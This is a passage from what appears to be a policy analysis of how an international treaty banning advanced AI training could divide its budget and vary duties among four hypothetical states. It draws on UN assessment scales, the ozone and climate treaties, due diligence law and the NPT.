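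This calculation applies the capacity half of the formula to national averages. In A, about $59,200 of each person's $66,700 is above the threshold, for a national total of $17.75 trillion. B's total is $5.25 trillion. In C, only $300 of the average $7,800 is above the threshold, for a total of $150 billion, and in D nothing is. C therefore has 0.65 per cent of the four countries' combined total and pays about $6 million.

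C's bill drops from $130 million to $6 million because its average income is only just above the threshold. The formula exempts 96 per cent of C's income but only 11 per cent of A's. Small changes in the threshold or in C's income therefore have a large effect on its bill. With a threshold of $5,000, C would pay $55 million, and with one of $7,800 it would pay nothing. If C's economy grew by 5 per cent while the others did not grow, its bill would more than double, to about $15 million. Such changes barely affect the shares of A and B, which are far above any plausible threshold, or of D, which is far below it.

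National averages also understate how much C can afford to pay. Baer and colleagues estimated how income is distributed within each country, so that rich people in poor countries count too. Suppose a fifth of C's people earn $24,000 and the rest earn $3,750. The average is still $7,800, but C now has $1.65 trillion of income above the threshold and pays about $67 million. This method is fairer, since a wealthy family in C can afford as much as an equally wealthy family in B. But it requires reliable surveys of household income, and it gives governments a reason to understate how much their richest citizens earn.

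Negotiators who combine capacity with responsibility must also choose how to do so. In *Who Should Pay?*, Beynon (2023) tested several options for climate finance. His main method multiplies a country's past emissions by its income per head. He found that the United States should carry at least 40 per cent of the burden in almost all his scenarios and that China was consistently among the top twenty contributors. The think tank ODI, however, had compared countries by income per head and emissions per head, and concluded that China did not qualify as a donor. Beynon objects that this counts population twice in China's favour. Two countries with the same income and emissions per head would receive equal bills even if one had twice as many people to pay.

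C's bill depends heavily on how the formula combines responsibility and capacity. Multiplying each state's share of computing by its income per head gives bills of about $927 million for A, $52 million for B and $20 million for C. Averaging the shares of computing and GDP gives $733 million, $125 million and $140 million, with about $2 million left for D, so C pays seven times as much. Ives (2025), in *Calculating countries' fair shares for addressing climate change*, built a dashboard that applies five such principles to national data. She intended it to help negotiators test their intuitions, not to promise a single right answer. With a similar dashboard, the delegates of B and C could at least see what each formula would cost them before they defended it as just.

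### Paying for benefits, and paying equally

Charging those who benefit could mean charging those who profit from dangerous AI or those whom the treaty protects, and the two readings would divide the costs very differently.

The argument about profits is that someone who gains from a wrong, even innocently, should not keep the whole gain while the victims pay to repair the harm. On this view, B cannot use its 5 per cent share of computing as a reason to pay little if its companies use A's models and its pension funds own shares in A's developers. B might object that its citizens never chose these benefits and could hardly have avoided them. Defenders can reply that the principle takes back part of an unearned gain and leaves nobody worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

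It is harder to say who has really gained. Shue points out that poor countries were mostly charged for what they received from industrialisation and often went into debt to buy it, though rich countries sometimes describe them as its beneficiaries. Likewise, a clinic in D that subscribes to a diagnostic AI system has already paid A for the benefit, and the agency shouldn't charge it again.

Protection from extinction, by contrast, benefits everyone. If each life counts equally, each person should pay the same. The four states have a billion inhabitants, so the charge is one dollar per person. C, with half the people, would pay half the budget. A dollar is 0.1 per cent of the average income in D and 0.0015 per cent in A. If the benefit is instead measured by the income that the treaty protects, each state pays the same as it would if costs were divided by GDP. Dividing the costs by benefit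 therefore requires first deciding what a state stands to lose.

The principle of sovereign equality supports charging every state the same amount. But $250 million each is 0.25 per cent of D's GDP and 0.00125 per cent of A's, the same gap as with the licensing office. D would do better to stay out and spend the money on its hospitals. There is still a case for charging every state a token amount, because the other Parties may resent hearing opinions on the budget from a Party that pays nothing.

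### Every state must gain in its own judgement

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty should leave out both redistribution and redress for past wrongs. They think that including these aims would prevent an agreement and so harm the poor countries the aims were meant to help.

*International Paretianism* (Posner and Weisbach, 2013) explains and defends the principle that a treaty must make at least one state better off and no Party worse off than it would be without the treaty. Each state judges this by its own perceived interests, which may include moral aims but mostly concern wealth and security. Posner and Weisbach present the principle as a limit on what is feasible, not as a standard of justice. A government could sign a treaty that satisfied the principle but was terrible for many of its own citizens.

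Posner and Weisbach use historical evidence to argue that states accept only treaties that serve their interests. The United States sought an ozone treaty after concluding that it would benefit even from acting alone. Liberal democracies joined human rights treaties but opted out of provisions that would have made them change their practices. Posner and Weisbach think a climate treaty that gave the United States $50 billion in benefits at a cost of $150 billion would fail. In his review *Climate Justice* (2012), Daniel Farber agrees that excessive moral demands could derail negotiations, but he thinks their book gives justice too little weight, given the developed world's special responsibility for climate change.

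Posner and Weisbach themselves raise another objection, that self-interested states will each want as much of the surplus as they can get, so bargaining power will decide the division and fairness will have no influence. They admit they do not know whether this is correct. They suggest that voters may punish a leader for accepting a loss but not for accepting a smaller gain than was available, which would leave well-meaning leaders some room to be fair.

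The principle of mutual gain is of little use in dividing the budget, because reducing the risk of extinction is worth so much that almost any division satisfies it. Suppose the treaty lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point a year, and each state values its own survival at just one year's GDP, which is far too low. The expected yearly gain is then $200 billion for A, $60 billion for B, $39 billion for C and $1 billion for D. Even D, the poorest state, would break even if it paid for the entire agency by itself.

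The principle is much more demanding when applied to the growth that states forgo, which for C might reach $200 billion a year after a decade. Whether C would want compensation then depends on how much risk it believes the treaty removes. Suppose C values its survival at thirty years of GDP, or $117 trillion. If it believes the treaty removes one percentage point of risk a year, it expects to gain $1.17 trillion a year and should join willingly. If it believes the treaty removes a tenth of a point, it expects to gain $117 billion a year and will want at least $83 billion a year in compensation, more than eighty times the agency's budget.

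C would also have a reason to conceal its fears, because a government that professes doubt appears to need a larger payment than one that admits alarm. The bluff is risky, because if A refuses to pay, a frightened C loses a treaty that it wanted. But A cannot measure how frightened C really is. Posner and Weisbach warn that a treaty's surplus is finite, whereas the sums people might demand for moral harms are potentially unlimited. The payments demanded by governments feigning scepticism could also grow until no agreement was possible.

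Each Party should gain from the treaty as a whole, counting both what it forgoes and what it receives in return. The agency's budget is too small to determine whether a state gains or loses, so negotiators can divide it by ability to pay with little risk of driving any state away. They do not need to invent a formula.

### The UN scale of assessments

The UN has long divided its regular budget broadly according to members' capacity to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the shares for 2025 to 2027. It starts from gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and makes allowance for debt and for low income per head. It then sets a minimum share of 0.001 per cent for every state and a maximum of 22 per cent, or 0.01 per cent for each of the least developed countries. The United States pays the full 22 per cent and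 China 20.004 per cent. The Assembly adopted the scale by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

The allowance for low income gives relief more gradually than a development threshold does. If a state's income per head is below the world average, it may deduct a share of its national income equal to 80 per cent of the percentage shortfall, and the states above the average make up the difference. The average in the four invented states is $30,000. C's income per head is 74 per cent below that, so it may deduct about 59 per cent of its national income, and its bill falls from $130 million to about $53 million. If its economy then grew by 5 per cent, it would pay about 7 per cent more, whereas under the threshold method its bill would more than double. The UN's method is therefore easier for a finance ministry to manage, though it protects the poor less precisely.

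Under the MIRI book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, parties would fund the agency's regular budget through assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and ceiling set by the agency's executive council. They could also make voluntary contributions for purposes such as safety research and training for member states.

Leaving the limits open is sensible, because the UN's limits depend on its large membership. Four Parties that each paid 22 per cent would raise only 88 per cent of a budget. With a ceiling of 50 per cent, the UN's cap for the least developed countries, and the rest divided by GDP, A would pay $500 million, B $303 million, C $197 million and D $100,000. B and C would cover the $167 million that the ceiling saves A, and would pay twice as much as A relative to GDP. Any ceiling makes the richest state pay a smaller share of its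 GDP than some poorer states.

Members' bills also rise if a large payer never joins. The Convention on Biological Diversity uses a scale derived from the UN's, but the United States is not a Party to it. Bolivia pays 0.018 per cent of the UN's budget and 0.023 per cent of the convention's. Several other rich countries have also stayed out of the convention's biosafety protocol, and Brazil pays 2.164 per cent of that budget, compared with 1.411 per cent of the UN's. If costs were divided by GDP, a coalition that began an AI treaty without A would have to find two-thirds of the money elsewhere.

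The UN scale is a poor guide to who creates AI risk. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose registers attracted much of the world's shipping, each pay the minimum of 0.001 per cent. Taiwan is important to chip-making but does not appear on the scale. Lacking a UN seat need not excuse a government from paying, since the General Assembly sets notional rates for the Holy See and the State of Palestine. However, Beijing would certainly resist a similar arrangement for Taiwan.

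A treaty could take account of responsibility as well as ability to pay, as UN peacekeeping does. The permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge on the ground that they have a special responsibility for peace. According to UN figures for 2025, China's peacekeeping rate was about 23.8 per cent and France's 4.6 per cent, both 19 per cent above their regular rates. The same surcharge would raise A's GDP-based share from $667 million to about $793 million, almost what it would pay if costs were divided by computing power. Because the surcharge would depend on being a frontier state, not on the number of chips declared, A could not reduce it by hiding a few chips.

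A treaty that adopted the UN scale would also take on the dispute over it. The General Assembly has asked its Committee on Contributions to review the method and report by the Assembly's eighty-second session, in 2027. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries and China, rejects any change intended to raise developing countries' contributions. A new treaty could copy whatever the UN decides. Its members would then avoid a second negotiation, but they would be using a formula designed for other purposes.

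### When a large payer withholds

States may not pay their share even after agreeing on a scale. According to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026), the UN began 2026 without any liquidity reserves after its lowest collections in seven years. By October, 141 members had paid in full, but members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) quotes an Indian delegate's complaint that one state owed over 90 per cent of that amount.

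In September 2026 the United States paid the UN $725 million (Reuters, *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*, 2026). This reduced its debt to the regular budget from about $2.04 billion to $1.31 billion. It still owed more than a full year's dues, which are $759 million, or 22 per cent of the $3.45 billion budget. But the payment protected its vote in the General Assembly for 2027, because under Article 19 of the UN Charter a member loses that vote only when its arrears exceed two years' contributions. An American official had said that any payments would depend on further UN reforms.

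Withholding can also change the scale. In 2000, after years of American arrears, the Assembly lowered the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent, partly to persuade Congress to release the money. The constitution of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, still sets the ceiling at 25 per cent.

An AI agency would be more vulnerable than the UN to a state withholding its payments, because its largest payer would also host most of the sites it inspects. If A stopped paying its $667 million, the agency would have a third of its budget left, and A could offer to resume payment in return for fewer inspections. A lower ceiling on any one state's share would weaken this threat but raise the bills for B and C. The agency in the MIRI report draft would be especially vulnerable because it would start with only two payers.

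Payment is a supporting duty for D because others can easily cover its share. It is a supporting duty for A only if the others would cover two-thirds of the budget. B and C could afford to fund the whole agency, at $606 million and $394 million, about 0.01 per cent of their GDP, but their legislatures might refuse to pay for inspecting A while A paid nothing. It would be wise to obtain their commitment in advance, as standby pledges in the treaty, and to build a reserve equal to one year's spending before the agency starts work.

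An AI agency should be able to keep unspent funds from the start. The UN used to have to return them to its members, including money it couldn't spend because dues arrived late. The General Assembly amended this rule on 30 June 2026 to ease the UN's cash shortage, but Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) finds that severe problems remain.

The funding clause of the MIRI book draft specifies no penalty for late payment. The executive council could treat non-payment as a violation and call for sanctions, but few Parties would want to sanction A over a budget dispute. Suspending a late payer's vote is a more credible threat, if it happens within months. Under a two-year rule like the UN's, A could withhold its money through eight updates of the chip register and still vote on the agency's budget.

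## How to write different duties into one treaty

Negotiators can divide a budget with a formula, but deadlines, reports and inspections are harder to vary from state to state. For each lighter duty, the treaty has to specify which states qualify, who decides this, when the lighter terms end and whether every Party then has the same duties. Environmental treaties have used most of the possible answers since the 1980s, and the ozone and climate treaties are old enough for their results to be compared.

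### Where a treaty can differentiate

*Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (Rajamani 2015) describes three kinds of treaty provision that treat states differently. Some give states different central obligations, such as emission targets for one group and none for another. Some set the same obligation but vary how states carry it out, with later deadlines, more convenient base years or milder responses to failure. Others promise money and technology to some states and require other states to provide them. An earlier presentation by Rajamani also lists differences in legal form, since the same target can be binding for one state and voluntary for another.

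A treaty can also differentiate between states without naming any group. A duty to act "as far as possible" applies to everyone but requires less of a state with few means. Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, counts such wording as a veiled form of differentiation. He also includes cases where a state accepts the common standard on the understanding that it will not actually be held to it. Even an identical percentage can place unequal demands on states. The 30 per cent cut in emissions that a 1985 protocol on sulphur pollution required of every Party was much easier for some countries than for others.

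The drafter can choose among five main devices, and can combine them.

| Device | Who decides a state's class | How a state leaves it | Do all end at the same duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Negotiators, when they adopt the text | Amendment or a decision of the Parties | Only if the text sets a date |
| Measurable threshold | Whoever measures the agreed figure | By crossing the line | Only if all cross it |
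| Grace period | A list or threshold | The period runs out | Yes |
| Standard that varies with capacity | The state at first, a court or committee in a dispute | There is no class, and the standard rises with its means | No |
| Self-set target | The state itself | By setting a new target | No |

Fixed lists are clear, but they go out of date. The Washington Treaty of 1922, which Stone cites as differentiation that did not favour the poor, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of large warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan came to resent its lower ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A list that named A as the only frontier state would be accurate today but could be wrong within a few years if C caught up.

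Thresholds adjust a state's duties automatically, provided that someone other than that state does the measuring. The World Trade Organization has no such measure, and members declare themselves to be developing countries. According to *Special and Differential Treatment Under the World Trade Organization*, developed members want to end special treatment for the more advanced developing countries, while developing members regard it as a right written into the treaties. China announced in September 2025 that it would seek no new special treatment in trade talks, but it still calls itself a developing country.

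Grace periods are meant to end with every state under the same duty, but the Parties can extend them. The patent exemptions for the least developed countries were originally due to end in 2006. Governments moved the general deadline to 2013, then 2021, then 2034. Cullet, in *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*, takes the earlier extensions as a sign that these countries have little to gain from the patent rules. He rejects the view that differential treatment should be temporary, because the gap between developed and developing countries has hardly closed. By the World Bank estimates he cites, developing countries produced 30 per cent of world output in 1974 and 32 per cent about four decades later.

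A drafter who accepts Cullet's argument would end the lighter terms when a state is ready, not on a fixed date. But the state may never be ready, or may never admit that it is. A fixed date avoids this problem but can arrive before the state has any laboratories or inspectors. Extending the deadline for a reporting duty does little harm, but for a duty that keeps everyone alive, the Parties would have to decide in advance what happens if the state still cannot comply by the date.

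### The ozone schedules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Under the current text of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, some developing countries may delay the required cuts by ten years to meet their basic domestic needs. The Parties decide which states count as developing countries. Such a state qualifies for the delay if its yearly consumption of the first group of controlled chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per head when it joined, or at any later time before 1999.

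A state using the delay could not consume more than 0.3 kilograms per head during it. Its later cuts started from that level or from its average consumption in 1995–1997, whichever was lower. This limited what a government could gain by building up its industry before the cuts began.

A ceiling per head treats people in different countries equally, but the damage to the ozone layer depends on total tonnes. C, with 500 million people, could have used 150,000 tonnes a year, five times as much as D. China and India together had about two billion people in 1990, so their ceilings allowed about 600,000 tonnes, roughly half of what the world had produced in 1986. The ceiling alone would not have saved the ozone layer, so the protocol also needed a date on which the developing countries' allowance fell to zero.

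Developing countries had to phase out CFCs by 2010, after a freeze in 1999 and cuts of 50 per cent in 2005 and 85 per cent in 2007. Developed countries had to do so by 1996. The gap was fourteen years instead of ten because the Parties moved the developed countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996, while the developing countries' delay still ran from the older schedule.

The Parties later applied the same approach to two families of substitutes. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to ozone than CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do almost none but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought them under the protocol.

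| Chemicals | Most developed countries | Most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | None from 1996 | None from 2010 | None from 2010 |
| HCFCs | None from 2020 | None from 2030 | None from 2030 |
| HFCs | 15% of baseline from 2036 | 20% of baseline from 2045 | 15% of baseline from 2047 |

The CFC and HCFC schedules end at zero for every country, apart from small exemptions, such as for servicing old equipment. Since January 2025, developing countries may use only 32.5 per cent of the HCFCs they used on average in 2009 and 2010. The HFC schedules never fully converge, because most developing countries permanently keep a higher percentage of their baseline and also calculate that baseline more generously.

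The text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) sets the baseline for most developed countries at their average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15 per cent of their HCFC baseline. For most developing countries, it is the 2020–2022 average plus 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline. Suppose two countries each have average HFC consumption of 100 units in their base years and an HCFC baseline of 100. The developed country would have a baseline of 115 units and a final allowance of about 17, compared with 165 and 33 for the developing country. The later base years also reward a government that lets consumption rise before measurement begins.

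The groups do not follow wealth closely. The ten countries with the latest dates include Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which are much richer per head than most of the world. Their governments argued that hot countries depend on air conditioning and that substitutes might work poorly in extreme heat. A rich state can get a later date because of need or because of a strong bargaining position, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

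The protocol has largely worked. UN agencies reported in 2023 that it had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it bans. Air measurements support this, showing that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, has been falling since the mid-1990s. Scientists who assess the ozone layer for the UN expect it to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

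The ten-year grace period made it easier for developing countries to join the protocol, but three other things also helped. A small number of companies made most CFCs and were able to sell the substitutes, a fund paid developing countries' conversion costs, and Parties restricted trade with states that stayed out. A treaty that copied only the grace period, which is the easiest part to copy, would leave out the fund and the trade restrictions.

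### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

Every Party had to stop making CFC-11 for ordinary uses by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades, but the leaks should have diminished. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that after 2012 its concentration had fallen only about half as fast as before. They estimated from measurements at remote stations that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The increase was mainly in the northern hemisphere, and the data suggested that it came from eastern Asia. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

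Remote stations show how much gas the world emits but give only a rough idea of where. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used two stations closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They combined spikes in the readings with computer models of the winds that had carried the air there. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The network had too few stations to locate the rest.

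The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told it that they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. Global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018, and roughly back to their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

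China's grace period had ended, and on paper its duty was the same as Germany's or Japan's, so the grace period was not directly to blame. The case shows that identical duties can fail if nobody checks compliance, and that checking can be slow. About six years passed between the start of the new emissions and the first published warning. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay. Montzka and colleagues judged in 2021 that further ozone loss would probably be limited if the decline in emissions lasted.

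### Kyoto's lists

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave binding emission targets to developed countries and none to developing ones. Rajamani calls this a stark form of differentiation, unique among environmental treaties. The protocol relied on lists from the 1992 climate convention. Annex I covered the industrial countries, including the former Soviet bloc, and Annex II covered the richer of these, which also had to provide finance. The Annex I countries were to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012.

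The lists did not reliably match wealth. Stone points out that Greece and Portugal had targets while Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore did not. The lists were also hard to change. Turkey had to lobby for years before the Parties removed it from Annex II in 2001. Belarus asked to take on a target, and the Parties adopted an amendment for it in 2006, but too few ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

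The listed countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some by buying credits from others. By 2012 the Annex I countries' combined emissions were about a tenth below the 1990 level. Most of that fall came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, which began before the protocol existed. From 1990 to 2012, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half, and China's roughly quadrupled.

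Critics blamed the lists for part of this rise, since a factory could escape the limits by moving to a country without them. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tested this idea with trade data for forty countries between 1995 and 2007. They compared trade between countries with and without targets, before and after the targets became binding, and measured the carbon emitted in producing the goods. In a 2015 paper they estimated that a Kyoto commitment raised the carbon emitted in producing a country's imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 per cent. An earlier paper found that commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but left the carbon footprint of countries' consumption roughly unchanged.

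If these estimates are right, the targets moved a good deal of pollution instead of preventing it. But the amount moved was small compared with the growth in world emissions. Glen Peters and colleagues estimated in 2011 that net transfers of emissions from developed to developing countries through trade grew from 0.4 billion tonnes in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008. That increase was about a seventh of the 8.5 billion tonnes or so by which world emissions rose over the same years, and Kyoto caused only part of it. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and had cheap labour and coal, so its exports would have boomed even without the protocol.

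The lists probably did more damage politically. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that set limits for developed countries without also committing developing ones. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, saying that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. But developing countries would almost certainly have refused binding targets in 1997, so a stricter list might have produced no protocol at all.

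### Self-set targets in Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned the lists for emission targets. Each Party sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. Rajamani (2016), in *Equity & Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes this as self-differentiation combined with "normative expectations" that each new target will go beyond the last and that developed countries will take the lead. Groups of states still matter elsewhere in the agreement. According to *Shifting Traction*, differentiation in finance, technology and compliance becomes more important as differentiation plays a smaller role in the targets.

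Rajamani had pointed out in a brief six months before the conference that self-set targets attract more states but give each Party less assurance that the others are doing their share. Almost every country submitted a target, but UNEP estimated in 2025 that even if all of them met their latest targets, the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century, well above the agreed goals. Removing the lists did not keep the United States in the agreement, which it has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

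Two treaties are too few to show which devices work best. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro, 2013) compared 23 environmental regimes, using experts' descriptions of their rules and results. States took on average 2.4 to 4.4 years less to ratify agreements that put Parties in different categories, though the effect was not significant in every test. These agreements also had better compliance. But they seemed somewhat less likely to solve the problem they addressed, perhaps because lighter duties weaken the treaty and favoured states lobby to keep them. That last finding is weak, and the samples were small. Still, the pattern fits both treaties, in that differentiation helps persuade states to join and a treaty needs a way to end it later.

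### Due diligence

A treaty can also give every state the same duty but make it a duty of conduct. This requires a state to make a proper effort, whereas a duty of result requires it to achieve something, such as zero production. Due diligence is the standard for judging that effort, and a rich state with satellites and a large police force has to do more than a poor one to meet it. The standard is also higher for more dangerous activities, and it rises as scientific knowledge grows.

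The International Court of Justice applied this standard to climate change in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one was unanimous and will be influential. The Court found that customary law, which applies even to states outside the climate treaties, obliges every state to use all means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. States must do so with due diligence and according to their common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and respective capabilities.

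A state with few means therefore has to do less, but the Court held that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. It described CBDR as a guide to interpreting environmental duties, even where a treaty does not mention it. It also held that a state's status as developed or developing can change with its circumstances, which weakens any argument that a state on a 1992 list belongs there permanently. States also have less freedom in setting their own targets, since the Court found that a Party to the Paris Agreement must choose a target capable of making an adequate contribution to the common goal.

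An earlier opinion bears more directly on haven states. It arose because Nauru wanted to sponsor a deep-sea mining company but feared it could not afford the liability. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that sponsoring states generally have the same responsibilities whether they are rich or poor. Otherwise, it warned, companies might set up in "sponsoring States of convenience". The chamber allowed for differences in capacity only where the rules did so, as with some duties of precaution.

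The MIRI book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses both kinds of duty. Parties must "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence, which is a duty of result. For collections of chips too small to need monitoring, they need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when buyers start combining these collections. D could meet that standard with a few trained customs officers, while A would have to analyse sales records across its whole economy.

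Due diligence would be a poor basis for the ban itself, because it can assign blame fairly and still leave the danger in place. If D did everything a poor country reasonably could and a dangerous project there still killed everyone, D would have broken no rule. For core duties, the treaty has to require the result and give D whatever help it needs to achieve it.

### When a grace period is safe

Grace periods suited CFCs because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total chlorine and bromine that reaches it over many years. Other states can therefore offset what a state emits during a ten-year grace period by cutting more themselves, as they can with greenhouse gases. If they notice late that it has emitted too much, they can still make up for some of it.

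A single catastrophe cannot be corrected in this way. In the earlier worked example, D's annual risk rose to 2 per cent when it became a haven for developers. If a ten-year grace period allowed this, the chance of catastrophe in D over the period would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). No extra restraint by A could cancel that risk. The grace period would have to end within about six months to keep the chance below 1 per cent.

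Some risks fall between these cases. Greenhouse gases accumulate gradually, but a large enough total might push the climate past a tipping point. Delay by some states is then tolerable only if the others keep the total below that level, which nobody knows exactly. AI research is similarly uncertain, because many small advances could accumulate harmlessly until one more makes a dangerous system possible.

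The drafter can often replace a grace period with a condition. The treaty can forbid D to host large clusters until it can run a register, instead of letting it host chips unmonitored until then. D then has as long as it needs, and the danger does not grow while it gets ready. The MIRI book draft applies conditions like this to everyone. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and operators must switch off hardware if nobody can verify what it is doing. Under a pandemic treaty, a laboratory without proper containment could continue ordinary diagnosis but could not handle the most dangerous pathogens.

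A condition is harsher on D than a grace period, because D cannot use the technology while it waits. D could lose access for good if rich states promised help and never delivered it. The treaty should therefore oblige the agency to supply temporary staff by a fixed date, so that D's access does not depend on another government's generosity.

### A table of duties for the four states

The MIRI book draft gives every Party the same 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find all its clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register. This amounts to a short grace period, although the ban on large training runs applies without delay. The danger depends on what an undeclared cluster could do in that time. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so about 97 chips could do it in 120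 days. If the period were doubled, about 49 chips would be enough.

A has the best practical case for an extension, because it has 80 per cent of the chips and would have to move many of them, but an extension would also be most dangerous there. D has almost nothing to count but may have no one to do it, so it needs help more than time. Inspecting D would be useful even if the inspector found no clusters.

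The table applies the devices to the main duties. The figures of 120 days, 24 hours, 90 days and 5 days come from the draft, and the other times and thresholds are illustrative.

| Duty | A | B | C | D | May it vary, and how? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ operations | At once | At once | At once | At once | No |
| No banned research | At once | At once | At once | At once | No |
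| Find, gather and register chip clusters | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days, with agency staff | Help only |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected site | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No |
| Update the chip register | Every 90 days | Every 90 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days | Yes, threshold: fewer than 5 clusters |
| Explain a suspected breach | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 15 days for 3 years | Yes, grace period |
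| Set up a national enforcement agency | 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years, with agency staff meanwhile | Yes, grace period with help |
| Watch sales of small lots of chips | Full tracking | Full tracking | Large dealers | Customs checks | Yes, capacity standard |
| Pay the regular budget | UN-type scale plus surcharge | UN-type scale | UN-type scale | Minimum share | Yes, scale, and threshold for frontier states |
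| Fund training and safety research | Own pledge | Own pledge | Own pledge | None expected | Yes, self-set target |

The agency should count D's clusters itself, because D could otherwise keep its lighter reporting duty by leaving some out. Once the agency finds a fifth cluster, D would move to the 90-day schedule automatically, with no vote and no amendment. Likewise, C should automatically owe the surcharge if it crosses the threshold for a frontier state, even if its government still calls the country developing.

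Each state can set its own pledges for training and research, because the ban does not depend on them. The treaty could still follow the Paris Agreement and expect each pledge to be at least as large as the last. The salaries of the temporary staff for D should come from the regular budget rather than from pledges, because without those staff nobody would enforce the research ban in D during its three-year grace period.

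D gets more time or help with most of the duties that may vary, but C gets only six extra months to set up its agency and a lighter duty to monitor chip sales. Neither concession comes close to making up for the growth C may forgo. C would benefit far more from a looser training limit, but that is the one concession the other states cannot safely make.

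## When some states keep what others give up

Differential treatment usually gives weaker states lighter duties. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does the reverse by letting five powerful states keep weapons it forbids to every other Party. A ban on training advanced AI could have a similar effect even without naming any privileged states, because the states that led in AI when the ban began would still have their models, chips and engineers.

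### Two classes divided by a date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, China little more than two years before the cutoff. A state that first tested after that date can join only as a non-nuclear state, which means giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five can veto.

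The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear states make them. The other Parties promise not to make or acquire such weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their nuclear material goes into bombs. The treaty does not require the five to admit inspectors. All Parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

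Article VI obliges every Party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline for disarmament and no limit on warheads. On its face, it requires only that states negotiate sincerely, even if the negotiations fail. In 1996, however, the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

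The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty in 2014 by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Six of them had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed the cases against the other three, Britain, India and Pakistan, without deciding whether any had broken the duty. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the Court's president decided it with a casting vote.

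### India's case against joining

The UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the reprint *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). India abstained and has never joined. During the negotiations its delegate, V. C. Trivedi, relied on a 1965 Assembly resolution calling for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India argued that the growth of existing arsenals was as much a part of proliferation as the spread of weapons to new states, and that a fair treaty would therefore make the nuclear powers stop producing weapons when the others renounced them.

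India also had a security reason to reject the treaty. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty would have let China keep its arsenal while India had neither a bomb nor a reliable promise of protection.

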